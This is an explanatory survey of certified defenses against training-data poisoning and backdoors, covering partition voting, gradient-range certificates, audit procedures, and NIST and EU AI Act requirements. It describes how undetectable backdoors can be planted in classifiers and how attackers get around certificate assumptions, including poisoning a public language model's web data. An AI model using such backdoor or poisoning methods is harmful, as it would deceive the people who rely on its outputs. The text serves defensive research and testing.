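Reading the training code can help, but a hired trainer may deliver only the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company later sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

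"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the trainer chose. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This guarantee covers only people who query the model, and someone who examined its weights might notice the signature check.

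Further training may not remove this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function and does not change under gradient descent. A client could at least notice that further training had no effect.

They also construct a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This construction is for random Fourier features, a method in which a network's hidden layer stays random and only the output weights w learn from data:

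h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a bell-shaped distribution, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a secret direction built in. Adding a small secret vector to x then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the prediction.

Nobody can efficiently tell the two distributions apart if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The researchers give an analogous backdoor for another kind of network with one random hidden layer. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few features in noisy data.

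Neither proof covers ordinary deep networks, where training changes every layer, and the researchers leave that case open. The random-feature backdoor is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' label-flip certificate applies to any features, so it would also apply to random features with this backdoor and certify the attacker's label.

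### Bounding the whole training run

Voting defenses treat each training run as a black box, whereas *Abstract Gradient Training* follows the run step by step and keeps a range for every weight. For example, suppose a weight is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the four examples in a batch have gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Normally the average gradient is 2.5, so the weight moves to 0.75.

Now suppose an attacker can replace one example, and the training code clips every gradient to between −5 and 5. The average gradient is highest, at 3.5, if the attacker replaces the 1 with a 5, and lowest, at 0.25, if they replace the 4 with a −5. The new weight therefore lies between 0.65 and 0.975. Because gradients depend on the weights, the gradients at the next step are also ranges, and the uncertainty grows. If every model within the final ranges gives the same prediction, the method certifies that prediction.

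With the simplest version, training usually takes less than twice as long as normal, but the ranges can be very loose. On an artificial dataset of 128 points, its final ranges had a total width of 339.7 and took two seconds to compute. An exact method reduced the total to 15.3 but took almost an hour. On MNIST with flipped labels, the simple version took seconds and partition aggregation took about 20 hours, but partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees at every attack size tested.

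The method follows the whole training run, but *Abstract Gradient Training* states that the certificates are valid only if the data order, starting weights and settings are the same with and without the attack. Relaxing these assumptions is possible in principle, but it takes more computation and gives weaker guarantees.

The certificate doesn't cover attacks on the data order, because a different order produces different batches and the resulting weights may fall outside the computed ranges. Tampering with a setting can be just as damaging. If an insider turns off clipping, a replaced example with a gradient of 1,000 raises the average in the example above to as much as 252.25, far outside the range the certificate allows.

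The basic certificate allows for the worst case, in which all the poisons fall into one batch. If the attacker cannot see or control the data order, the defender can optionally assume that the poisons are spread evenly and get a stronger guarantee that holds with high probability. An attacker who controls the order can invalidate this stronger guarantee by putting all the poisons into one batch.

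### Checking the training process

Reproducible builds address software tampering by having independent parties compile the same source code and check that the resulting programs are identical. This exposes a compromised build server but not malicious lines in the source, because everyone would compile them into the same malicious program.

A second party can also retrain the model. With partition aggregation, the checker can retrain just a random sample of the base models. A dishonest trainer has to tamper with at least ten of the 50 base models to overturn the 30–12–8 vote. A checker who retrains ten chosen at random has about a 92% chance of including at least one of those, and the retraining takes 15 minutes of computing.

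Checking a model by retraining it and comparing the weights is simple only if an honest run always gives identical weights. Otherwise the checker has to accept small differences, and a dishonest trainer could hide some tampering within them. The trainer and checker also need independent software, since a compromised library used by both would plant the same backdoor in both runs. The checker has to see the training data, which may be private, and retraining doubles the compute needed for a single large model.

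A proof of training is meant to make a second training run unnecessary. The trainer supplies cryptographic evidence that a specified algorithm ran on specified data, and the client can check the evidence with little computation. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the random numbers used in training need protection too, because a backdoor can be hidden in them alone. The client could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, a method that works as long as at least one server is honest.

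For partition aggregation, such a proof could show that each base model learned from its own partition with the agreed seed. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than training, and the proof shows only that the specified code ran, so the client still has to know that the code is safe. If the client hired the trainer for its expertise, including the choice of algorithm, there may be no agreed specification to check the run against. The researchers leave that harder case to future work.

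## How should a certified defense be tested?

A proof of training can show that the agreed code ran, but testing can catch errors in that code that break the certificate's conditions. A sound certificate cannot fail inside its threat model, so if a tester makes nine allowed changes and flips a prediction with a certified radius of 9, either the certificate's proof is wrong or the program does not do what the proof describes. With bagging, the certificate could also be false by chance, but this is unlikely if the failure probability is small.

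The meaning of a successful attack therefore depends on where the attack falls.

| Attack | What success shows |
|---|---|
| Allowed actions, within the radius | The proof or the code contains an error |
| Allowed actions, above the radius | The prediction's real robustness is below the size of this attack |
| Actions or inputs the certificate does not cover | The threat model does not match the attacker, though the certificate is still true |

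Published tests don't always separate these cases. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) poisons the training data of malware detectors and tries six defenses, including partition aggregation with five partitions. None consistently stopped the attack. But five partitions can certify at most two changes, so the result can count against the certificate only if the attacker made no more than two.

A procedure that distinguishes the cases has four steps. Each has some published precedent, mostly in work on differential privacy and on certificates for altered inputs. Applying these steps to voting defenses follows from the proof, but arXiv searches found no one who had done it.

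### Step one: write down the threat

A tester cannot tell whether an attack was within the radius without knowing what the radius counts. The written statement should list:

- the unit, such as an example, a domain or a contributor;
- the actions the attacker may take, with any limit on their size;
- the data sources the attacker can reach;
- the components the proof trusts, such as a tokenizer, a pretrained model or the training code;
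- the inputs the certificate covers.

With its four separate limits, Rose and Oprea's threat vector covers more of this list than the single radius that earlier certificates usually report. It omits sources and trusted components, so a tester has to add those.

Leaving the unit vague can cause bugs. Some privacy guarantees cover adding or removing a record, and others cover replacing one. If attackers can only replace records, the size of the dataset is constant and the code can use it freely. If they can add records, the size depends on the data. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 12 open-source differential privacy libraries. Opacus, a widely used library, computed a training setting from the size of the dataset even though its guarantee covered adding and removing records. A voting defense would make the same mistake if it used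 the size of the pooled data to set the number of training steps for every base model, because one inserted record could then change all 50 models.

### Step two: insert one record and rerun

Partition aggregation's proof requires that one inserted or deleted record change at most one base model. A tester can check this directly:

1. Run the whole pipeline twice on the same raw data. If any base model's weights differ, training is not deterministic, and the tester has to fix that first.
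2. Insert one record where raw data enters the system, before any cleaning, and rerun everything, including the choice of settings.
3. Compare each partition's processed data with the first run, then compare each base model's weights.
4. Count the base models whose data or weights changed.

The proof predicts that the test record will change only one model. If it changes more, the proof does not support the stated radius, even if no prediction has flipped. If a model's weights changed but the data in its partition did not, the record affected that model through something shared, such as a common feature extractor or a setting tuned on the pooled data. If no model changed, a filter has usually discarded the record, so the tester should try one that passes the filter.

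If a scheme deliberately copies each record into several partitions, as in the general version by Gosch and colleagues, the tester should compare the number of partitions an inserted record reaches with the number the proof allows. With bagging, the tester instead checks the share of models the record reaches. If 1,000 models each draw 1,000 examples from 50,000, an inserted record should reach about 20 models, so a count of 60 would point to a broken sampler.

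The first comparison requires only the preprocessing, so a tester can run it on hundreds of records and retrain the models for a few of them.

The measured count is a lower bound on the worst case, since another record might change more models. Dividing the radius by this count, as in the correction for shared preprocessing, therefore gives the largest radius the defender could claim. A new certificate would still need a proof that no record changes more models than the measured count.

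#### Precedents from privacy auditing

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that a single record can expose a bug behind a proved guarantee. They audited a training method that was claimed to reach 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with an ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art. They gave one MNIST test image a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner, then trained 100,000 models with that image in the training set and 100,000 without it.

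The audit classified a model as trained on the added image if its loss on that image was below a threshold. The loss was below the threshold for 4.922% of the models trained on the image and 0.174% of those trained without it, a ratio of 28. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of about 1.2. After allowing for chance, the results indicate that the true ε was at least 2.79.

The cause was a coding error. The program divided by the batch size one time too many when calculating how much noise to add, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's developers accepted the finding and began fixing the code.

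This matters for poisoning because differential privacy also yields poisoning certificates. In the earlier example, where "cat" has a probability of 60% and the runner-up 24%, an ε of 0.21 certifies the prediction against changes to two records, but an ε of 2.79 certifies it against none, so anyone who relied on the published code would have claimed a guarantee they didn't have.

Tramèr and colleagues used 200,000 models in their audit, but they say 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. They chose the image by trying 25 candidates, then discarded every model from that search so that a lucky result could not inflate the evidence. They also stress that a failed attack would not have confirmed the guarantee, because the guarantee covers every possible record and they had tried only a few.

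*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines an approach that takes less computation because it trains only one model, and reports that its estimates can fall well short of the true privacy loss. Partition aggregation is easier to audit because its training has no randomness, so one rerun gives a definite answer for the inserted record.

Cebere and colleagues come closest to the rerun test. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every noise-adding function. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one record, with the same random numbers, and makes those functions return the recorded outputs. Everything else in the program should now be identical, so any difference means private data has reached a place it should not. The tool can also check whether the input to each of these functions changed by more than the maximum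 the code declares. They found 13 violations, but there may be more, because they stopped auditing each implementation at its first bug.

#### Choosing the record

A random record will miss most shared steps, so the tester should insert records that target them.

| Record to insert | Step it can expose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The only record with a certain label | A list of labels that the code infers from the data | Cebere and colleagues |
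| A number far outside the usual range | Pooled scaling, or a range that the code infers from the data | Cebere and colleagues |
| An infinite or undefined number | Clipping and averaging | Cebere and colleagues |
| A page that quotes a passage from each of many sites | Deduplication across partitions | The voting proof |
| A page that repeats an invented word thousands of times | A vocabulary built from pooled text | The voting proof |
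| An example of the rarest class | Class balancing | The voting proof |
| Any record, placed first in the file | Partitions that depend on position | The voting proof |

Diffprivlib, one of the audited libraries, had a bug: it inferred the possible classes from the training labels, so one record from a rare class could change the structure of the model. In a voting defense, the same bug would give all 50 base models an extra output.

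A check such as "if the value is above 5, set it to 5" does not change an undefined number (NaN), because the comparison is false. Of the libraries Cebere and colleagues tested, only Google's handled such inputs consistently. A poisoning certificate that relies on clipping gradients could fail if undefined numbers pass through the clipping step.

*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) uses partition voting for systems that write a short program from examples of its inputs and outputs. It fixes the vocabulary before splitting the examples, because if the system collected new constants from corrupted examples, one bad row could affect several partitions and void the certificate.

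#### Testing the vote counter

The tester can also check the code that counts votes without training anything. The proof assumes the attacker can choose the vote of every model they reach, so the tester can overwrite votes directly. In the 30–12–8 vote, switching any nine models from "cat" to "dog" must leave "cat" as the answer. If the prediction code breaks the resulting 21–21 tie in favor of "dog", the radius of 9 is false. This mistake is easy to make when one function picks the winner and another calculates the radius.

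Rounding can also break a guarantee. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited rounding errors as small as 10^−13 to attack certificates for altered inputs. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number. Partition aggregation is safer because votes are whole numbers. Before the final rounding down, its radius is a whole number or ends in one half, so a tiny error can lower the rounded result by one but cannot raise it. Bagging calculates its radius from estimated probabilities, so it lacks this protection.

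### Step three: attack above the radius

Once the implementation passes, the tester can use larger attacks to measure how much robustness the certificate misses. The tester should plot certified accuracy and accuracy under attack against the attack budget, expressed in the certificate's unit. Accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the two curves. If accuracy under attack falls below certified accuracy at any budget, the tester has found a bug.

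Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be compared fairly only if both are measured on the same test inputs and under the same rules. Certified accuracy allows the attacker to change the training data differently for each input, so the tester should attack inputs one at a time. Using one poisoned dataset for all inputs would make the gap between the two accuracies look larger than it is.

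The tester also has to tailor the attack to the defense. An attacker who knows the hash function can train copies of the base models, find those that favor the right answer by the smallest margin, and poison their partitions. In the ImageNet experiments, voting resisted one trigger and failed against another, so the tester should try several attacks at each budget and report the strongest.

Researchers have received this advice for years but haven't always followed it. Abad and colleagues write that they "almost never" do, but in the paper's detailed count, about 58% of the defenses reviewed considered an attacker who knows the defense (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). Tests should also include simple attacks. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, the old BadNets patch succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defense.

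Their guidelines are the closest thing to a poisoning-specific standard found in an arXiv search for 2025 and 2026, though the search could have missed others. The guidelines include using varied models, datasets and attacks, repeating each experiment, and reporting running time and the defense's effect when there is no attack. Over ten runs, the attack's success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses. None of the guidelines concerns certificates, so they help with this step but not with the other three.

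The choice of targets matters as much as the choice of attack. Xu and colleagues rank test inputs by how hard they are to poison, using only information from a clean model. They want attackers to report results on the hardest inputs, but someone testing a defense should include the easiest ones.

An attack success rate of zero also needs an explanation. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) studies systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It recommends reporting the refusal rate and the loss of ordinary accuracy alongside the attack's success rate, and distinguishing between excluding a document because of its source and recognizing that its content is bad. For a defense with several layers, the paper recommends testing every combination, since testing one layer at a time cannot show how they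 interact.

### Step four: attack each assumption

The remaining attacks are designed to fall outside the threat model. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) is an early example, aimed at certificates that cover only changes to an image up to a certain distance. Its attack changes an image by more than that distance, but in ways that people barely notice. In one case, the classifier mislabeled the altered image and certified the wrong label with a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. The certificate was technically correct because it covered only small changes to the altered image.

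*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) targeted a different assumption. It poisoned the training data of models whose certificates cover only changes to the input, and tried to shrink the radii those models could certify.

To test a poisoning certificate, the tester tries to get around each assumption in the threat statement. The test report should state how much money or what access the attacker needs, as well as how many examples. Ten examples might require ten free comments, ten purchased domains or a break-in at the company that stores the data, and only the defender knows which applies.

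### A web-text classifier with 50 partitions

Suppose a company builds a classifier that sorts web pages about health into "information" and "advertising". It trains on 500,000 pages from 60,000 domains and labels each page with the tag its site gave it. The pipeline removes repeated paragraphs, builds a vocabulary from the most frequent words, and hashes each page's domain to one of 50 partitions. It uses no pretrained model. The likely attacker sells food supplements and wants a sales page to be classified as "information".

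The threat statement uses the domain as its unit, so the attacker may add, delete or rewrite any number of pages on a domain and give them any tags. The proof assumes that the code, its settings and the crawler's record of where each page came from can be trusted. The certificate covers the exact text of a page.

The company then inserts a page that repeats an invented word 5,000 times. This changes the vocabulary, and all 50 base models change. The company switches to a fixed word list that it compiled before the crawl, and adds the list to its trusted components. Next, it inserts a page that copies a paragraph from each of 12 sites. The deduplication rule keeps the new copies and deletes the old ones, which changes 12 models. The company moves deduplication inside each partition. After that, none of 200 inserted records changes more than one model. The repairs lower accuracy from 91% to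 89%.

The first attacks above the certified radius all fail because they use new domains, and the crawler skips any domain less than two years old. These failures don't show that the defense works, so the company repeats the attacks with older domains. It attacks 500 test pages one at a time, first with one poisoned page per domain and then with 1,000.

| Domains the attacker controls | Certified accuracy | Accuracy, one page per domain | Accuracy, 1,000 pages per domain |
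|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | 74% | 88% | 76% |
| 10 | 58% | 86% | 61% |
| 20 | 23% | 81% | 27% |
| 50 | 0% | 66% | 1% |

With one page per domain, the classifier seems far more robust than its certificate guarantees. With 1,000 pages per domain, the gap almost disappears, because the owner of a domain can publish enough pages to control one base model, as the proof assumes. A company that tested only the one-page attack would overestimate its safety margin.

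The last step tries to get around the threat statement.

| Assumption | Attack | Cost to the attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls at most ten domains | Buy 11 old domains whose names hash to different partitions | About $660 | Exceeds the budget |
| Only the owner puts text on a domain | Post comments on 300 domains | A script and no money | Reaches all 50 partitions |
| The settings are safe | Edit the configuration file | Write access to the company's code | Changes all 50 models |
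| The sales page is fixed | Write 20 versions and keep the weakest | An afternoon | Median radius falls from 8 to 2 |

After the company starts removing comment sections before storing pages, the planted text survives on only 9 of the 300 domains. But an attacker could post on thousands more, so every domain that stores the attacker's text has to count toward the budget.

The company now has to describe all this to its customers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that people can mistake a certificate for a promise that a prediction is correct or that nobody has tampered with it. They point out that a classifier that gives every input the same label could certify all of them. The statement should therefore say what stays the same, under which changes, and for what share of inputs. It should keep proved figures apart from measured ones and name what the proof trusts.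 It should also allow for the possibility that the training data already contains poison. The company writes:

> We tested our classifier on 500 pages that our staff labeled by hand. For 58% of them, its label is correct, and we can prove it would have been the same if the training pages on any ten domains had been different, missing or wrongly tagged. A domain counts toward the ten if an attacker can place text on it that we store, including comments. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with our word list, code, settings or record of where pages came from. It covers only the exact text of each page, so a seller who rewrites a page may find a version with a weaker guarantee or none. It does not show that the label of any other page is correct. Eleven domains old enough for our crawler cost about $660. We inserted only 200 records as a test, and none changed more than one of the 50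 models. The strongest attack we tried with ten domains lowered accuracy from 89% to 61%, and no attack with ten domains can lower it below 58% on these pages if our assumptions hold.

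## Do narrow certificates give assurance or false confidence?

The health-page company needed a long paragraph to tell its customers what its certificate covers, and many buyers would notice only the word "certified". Cullen and colleagues consider this a security risk. They argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater", the appearance of protection, than actual security. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend narrow certificates. They accept that a certificate covers only small, precisely defined changes, but consider that protection the minimum a model needs in a security-critical job.

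Both papers are about test-time attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model. Only some of the arguments also apply to poisoning.

### Can a certificate show that an attack has happened?

At test time, a certificate guarantees that no change smaller than a distance r alters the label of a particular input. One common method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and counts the labels that the model gives. The radius is

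r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p and q are the estimated shares of the leading label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 90% and q = 10%, the radius is 0.64.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photo of a panda so that the model labels 90% of its noisy copies "gibbon" and 10% "panda". The formula gives "gibbon" a radius of 0.64, as it would for an unaltered photo of a gibbon with the same shares. Cullen and colleagues call this the paradox of "detection without distinction". The radius is a distance to the nearest input with a different label, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the altered panda, that nearest input may be the original photo. Attacked and clean inputs can both have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show whether an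 input was attacked.

This seems to conflict with a theorem by Mangal and colleagues, which shows that a certified input is not adversarial if the attacker cannot move an input farther than the certified distance. If the attacker in the example can move a photo by at most 0.5, the original lies within the certified distance of 0.64 from the altered version, so the model gives both the same label and the attack has failed. If the attacker can move it by 1, the theorem does not apply. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning, so the disagreement is about whether a defender can know the attacker's limit.

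When strangers upload the images, the defender usually can't know whether an attacker's changes stay within the limit the certificate assumes, because the defender never sees the originals. Nothing stops the attacker from exceeding that limit.

The same logic applies to poisoning, since a poisoned dataset can produce the same vote, and so the same radius, as a clean one. But the defender sometimes has a better idea of the attacker's limit, because the defender decides who can contribute data. A company that takes data only from 60 contracted hospitals knows there are 60 possible sources.

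Underestimating the attacker's limit does more damage with poisoning than with test-time attacks. At test time, an attacker who exceeds the limit on one photo does not affect the guarantees for other photos, but poisoning changes the dataset behind every prediction. If a defender assumes at most nine changes and the attacker made 40, every certificate with a radius below 40 no longer guarantees its prediction. However, the defender has to investigate the number of changes only once for each dataset.

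Any defense has to assume something about the attack. NIST describes research showing that, without such an assumption, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. Filters that look for poisons often leave their assumptions unstated, whereas a certificate states them in the theorem.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. A test-time attacker who sees the certified radius knows that no smaller change can work and can start searching at that radius. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

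This concern is weaker for poisoning, because the attacker has to act before training and the voting proof holds even against an attacker who knows everything. Still, if a company published a radius for each prediction, an outsider without the training data could find the weakest predictions and target them before the next training run. A single figure for the whole test set, like the 58% in the health-page example, reveals much less.

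### Does a certificate end the arms race?

Mangal and colleagues argue that certificates end a cat-and-mouse game. Inside its threat model, a certificate already allows for attacks that nobody has invented.

This argument applies fully to poisoning. Koh and colleagues beat five outlier filters by designing poisons for each one, but no poison design can flip a prediction with a certified radius of 9 using nine changes. Levine and Feizi's 2020 certificates still hold for the models they trained.

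One part of the argument needs fewer assumptions for poisoning than for test-time attacks. At test time, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack only if small changes to an image never change its true label, so Mangal and colleagues assume that natural inputs from different classes lie at least twice as far apart as the attacker can move an input. A poisoning attacker who does not alter the test image cannot change its true label, so this assumption is unnecessary.

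A certificate does not carry over to a model trained on new data, however, and NIST notes that the real poisoning attacks it documents all relied on systems that kept learning after release. Besides the attacks on Tay and Gmail, it describes one on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused that family to be misclassified. Suppose such a system retrains every day and an attacker can add five files a day. By the second day the attacker has added ten files, so a radius of 9 no longer covers the attack, even if the defender recomputes the radius daily.

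Outside the certificate's scope, the arms race continues over access to the training data. Attackers look for openings in comment sections, old domains and unsigned code, and defenders respond with account checks and access controls. Outlier filters failed because defenders had to guess what the poisons would look like, and these measures don't require that guess.

### Is resistance to poisoning a minimum requirement?

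The other main argument for narrow certificates is that resistance to tiny changes to an input is a reasonable minimum requirement. If two images look the same to people, a model that labels them differently must be wrong about at least one, so a model that is always right would resist such changes. This argument is harder to apply to poisoning.

Training data is supposed to change the model. Suppose a detector labels a new virus "harmless" with a certified radius of 9. If analysts add nine correctly labeled samples of the virus to the training set, the theorem guarantees that the detector will still label it harmless. The guarantee that protects against nine poisons also prevents the detector from learning from nine honest examples that its label is wrong. The achievable radius also varies between tasks. If the lethal dose conjecture is true, any defense can tolerate fewer poisons on tasks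 that require more clean examples.

No single number of changes can be the minimum that a certificate should cover for every task. A more modest rule would be that one anonymous contributor should not be able to change an important prediction alone. But a missing certificate would not prove that a contributor could do so.

Their claim that accuracy and robustness need not conflict does not carry over either. It depends on the same separation between classes, and NIST, writing later about the same test-time attacks, calls the trade-off inherent. A voting defense loses accuracy because each model gets less data, and well-separated classes do not make up for that on hard tasks.

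### What would a buyer need to know?

Cullen and colleagues say that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing a certified defense. Papers typically emphasize a method's relative benefits and mention the hardware. Practitioners also need to know how much memory and time the method takes, whether it can run in parallel, how hard it is to deploy, and how it performs on data like their own.

Two test-time methods place different demands on hardware. Randomized smoothing runs the model many times on each input, but the runs can be spread over any number of graphics processors, and each needs only enough memory for one copy of the model. Interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through the network, usually needs a single pass, but that pass takes so much memory and time that it limits the size of the model. Which method is more practical depends on the buyer's equipment.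 The VNN-COMP competition compares methods like interval bound propagation on shared code and prescribed hardware, but it does not include randomized smoothing.

Poisoning defenses need such criteria at least as much. Partition aggregation requires many short training runs, and every model must then make a prediction for each input. Range-tracking methods require one longer run and may certify less. The methods also count different kinds of change to the training data. A fair competition would first have to specify the attacker, for example "anyone who can add 20 emails to the training set", and then report what each method can prove against that attacker.

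A poisoning radius counted in contributors is easier to understand than a test-time radius in one respect. A test-time radius of 2 means little on an unfamiliar dataset, because all the natural inputs might lie within that distance or none might, whereas a radius of nine contributors is clear. The buyer still needs to know how hard the contributors are to corrupt, since nine anonymous accounts may cost nothing to create, while nine hospitals would be very hard to corrupt.

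Software quality also matters, and Cullen and colleagues suggest following OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project that checks both the code and the proofs. With a shared, audited vote counter, buyers would not have to trust each seller's own version.

### Does the word "guaranteed" mislead people?

Cullen and colleagues' main concern about words like "guaranteed" is that a company may believe its model is certifiably safe and see no need for other protection. They argue that partial protection may not be better than none, because a false sense of security can draw attention away from measures that would do more.

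This is plausible, and they call for attention to how the framing of certificates affects users' expectations, but they give no direct evidence that users or buyers misread robustness certificates. The user studies they cite are about differential privacy, and examine how expectations of privacy shape people's habits and how explaining the mechanism affects their confidence.

Differential privacy shows what can happen when a proved guarantee is used in production. NIST reports that developers often choose weak settings to keep their results useful, citing the 2020 US Census, which used an ε of 19.61. Apart from a small failure probability, that ε allows one record to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 330 million. The theorem still holds, but the guarantee is very weak on its own. NIST says the actual privacy is hard to estimate and recommends testing it alongside the proof.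 Its section on poisoning contains no similar recommendation for certificates.

There is little evidence on production use of certified defenses. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues wrote that few practitioners had adopted them and that companies were willing to deploy vulnerable models anyway. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues still rated certification research projects at a low level of technology readiness. Both judgments are mainly about test-time defenses. Neither paper, nor NIST's section on poisoning, documents a production system that relies on a certified poisoning defense.

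### What do official texts ask for?

NIST gives certified methods more support against test-time attacks than against poisoning. It names three types of test-time defense that have proved resilient, and two of them, randomized smoothing and formal verification, produce certificates.

Its short paragraph on backdoors lists four certified defenses against poisoning: partition aggregation, Finite Aggregation, FCert and BagFlip, which combines bagging with noise added to both training examples and test inputs. It cautions that most backdoor defenses target one kind of image classifier and triggers with a fixed pattern, and calls for more research. That caution matters less for partition aggregation, because the voting proof does not depend on the type of network. A more relevant warning would be that the radius certified for a clean photo does not cover the same photo with a trigger added.

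Pointwise certificates fit targeted poisoning best, but NIST does not mention voting in its discussion of these attacks. It calls them "notoriously challenging to defend against" and recommends access controls, data validation, and records of where data came from. It also mentions differential privacy but warns that it can reduce accuracy. For poisoned models and components from suppliers, it calls robust design a critical open problem.

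Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, which quotes the Act, these systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The technical solutions must be appropriate to the risks and circumstances.

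The article names data poisoning and model poisoning separately. As quoted by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, it says that providers must include, "where appropriate", measures against attacks on the training data set (data poisoning) and on "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). The same sentence also lists inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

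A certificate for fine-tuning data addresses data poisoning but does not cover the pretrained model, so it could not satisfy the whole list. The required measures should also "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. A voting defense can limit the effect of an attack but cannot detect one. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces a detected attack back to the responsible training examples, which would help with the response.

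That sentence doesn't require a mathematical proof. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes robustness in machine learning broadly, including unwanted changes in a model's output that no attacker caused. A voting certificate covers some of those changes too, because a proof against nine poisoned examples also holds for nine accidental labeling mistakes.

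Article 15 does not apply yet. Its original date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in biometrics, employment, education or migration | 2 December 2027 |
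| Systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until the standards are finished, it is hard to predict what evidence of protection against poisoning will satisfy an assessor.

Buyers may also misunderstand the word "certified" because the law requires some high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. A seller can compute a mathematical certificate without any outside body.

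### When is a narrow certificate worth having?

An attacker with several options will usually take the cheapest. A certificate therefore adds security mainly by making the cheapest attack more expensive. That is likely under the following conditions:

- The likely attackers would act through the data that the certificate covers.
- The defender has evidence, from outside the dataset, of how many contributors could be hostile.
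- An attacker cannot easily create more contributors.
- The attacker cannot reach the components that all the base models share.
- The important predictions have radii above the expected number of hostile contributors, and the vote is still accurate enough to use.

#### Sixty hospitals

Suppose 60 hospitals build a classifier for lung scans. Each trains one base model on its own scans, and a coordinator counts the models' votes. If 45 models classify a scan as benign and 15 as malignant, and ties go to benign, the certified radius is 15 hospitals.

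If the hospitals pooled their scans and trained one model, a single dishonest employee might be able to poison it. With voting, an attacker has to corrupt at least 16 hospitals to change this prediction. The coordinator knows every member and checks new ones, so the attacker cannot add fake hospitals.

The coordinator can also estimate the attacker's budget. If each hospital independently has a 2% chance of being controlled by an attacker, the chance that more than five are controlled is about 0.1%. A scan with a radius of 15 is then safe by a wide margin, but a scan with a vote of 33 to 27 has a radius of only 3, so a doctor should look at it closely.

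The proof holds even if a hostile hospital's model votes however the attacker likes. So if each hospital writes its own training code, the radius also covers tampered code and settings at up to 15 hospitals, which an ordinary data certificate would not.

The estimate fails if the hospitals share a weakness. If 20 of them use record-keeping software from the same supplier, one break-in at that supplier could corrupt 20 votes. The coordinator should then count suppliers as well as hospitals. A pretrained model shared by all 60 hospitals would be a bigger problem, because it could affect every vote.

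#### Open web data and a public model

Suppose a company collects 50,000 examples of software use from public websites, splits them into 500 partitions, and fine-tunes the same public language model on each. The experiment with tool-choosing models had this structure, and its median certificate covered 249 changes. If the company got the same result, it could advertise its assistant as "provably robust to 249 poisoned examples".

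The claim is true for at least half of its test questions, with the public model taken as given. But anyone who can publish 250 examples on the sites the company collects from can exceed the certificate's budget, and a script posting comments might do that for free. An attacker could also go through the public model, because the certificate does not cover the web text that model learned from. If the attacker planted a backdoor there and it survived the fine-tuning, the attacker's answer could have a large certified radius too.

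The certificate rules out attacks that make a few changes to the fine-tuning data, but it would hardly hinder an attacker who can plant 250 comments. The company might get more protection from discarding comment sections than from 500 training runs.
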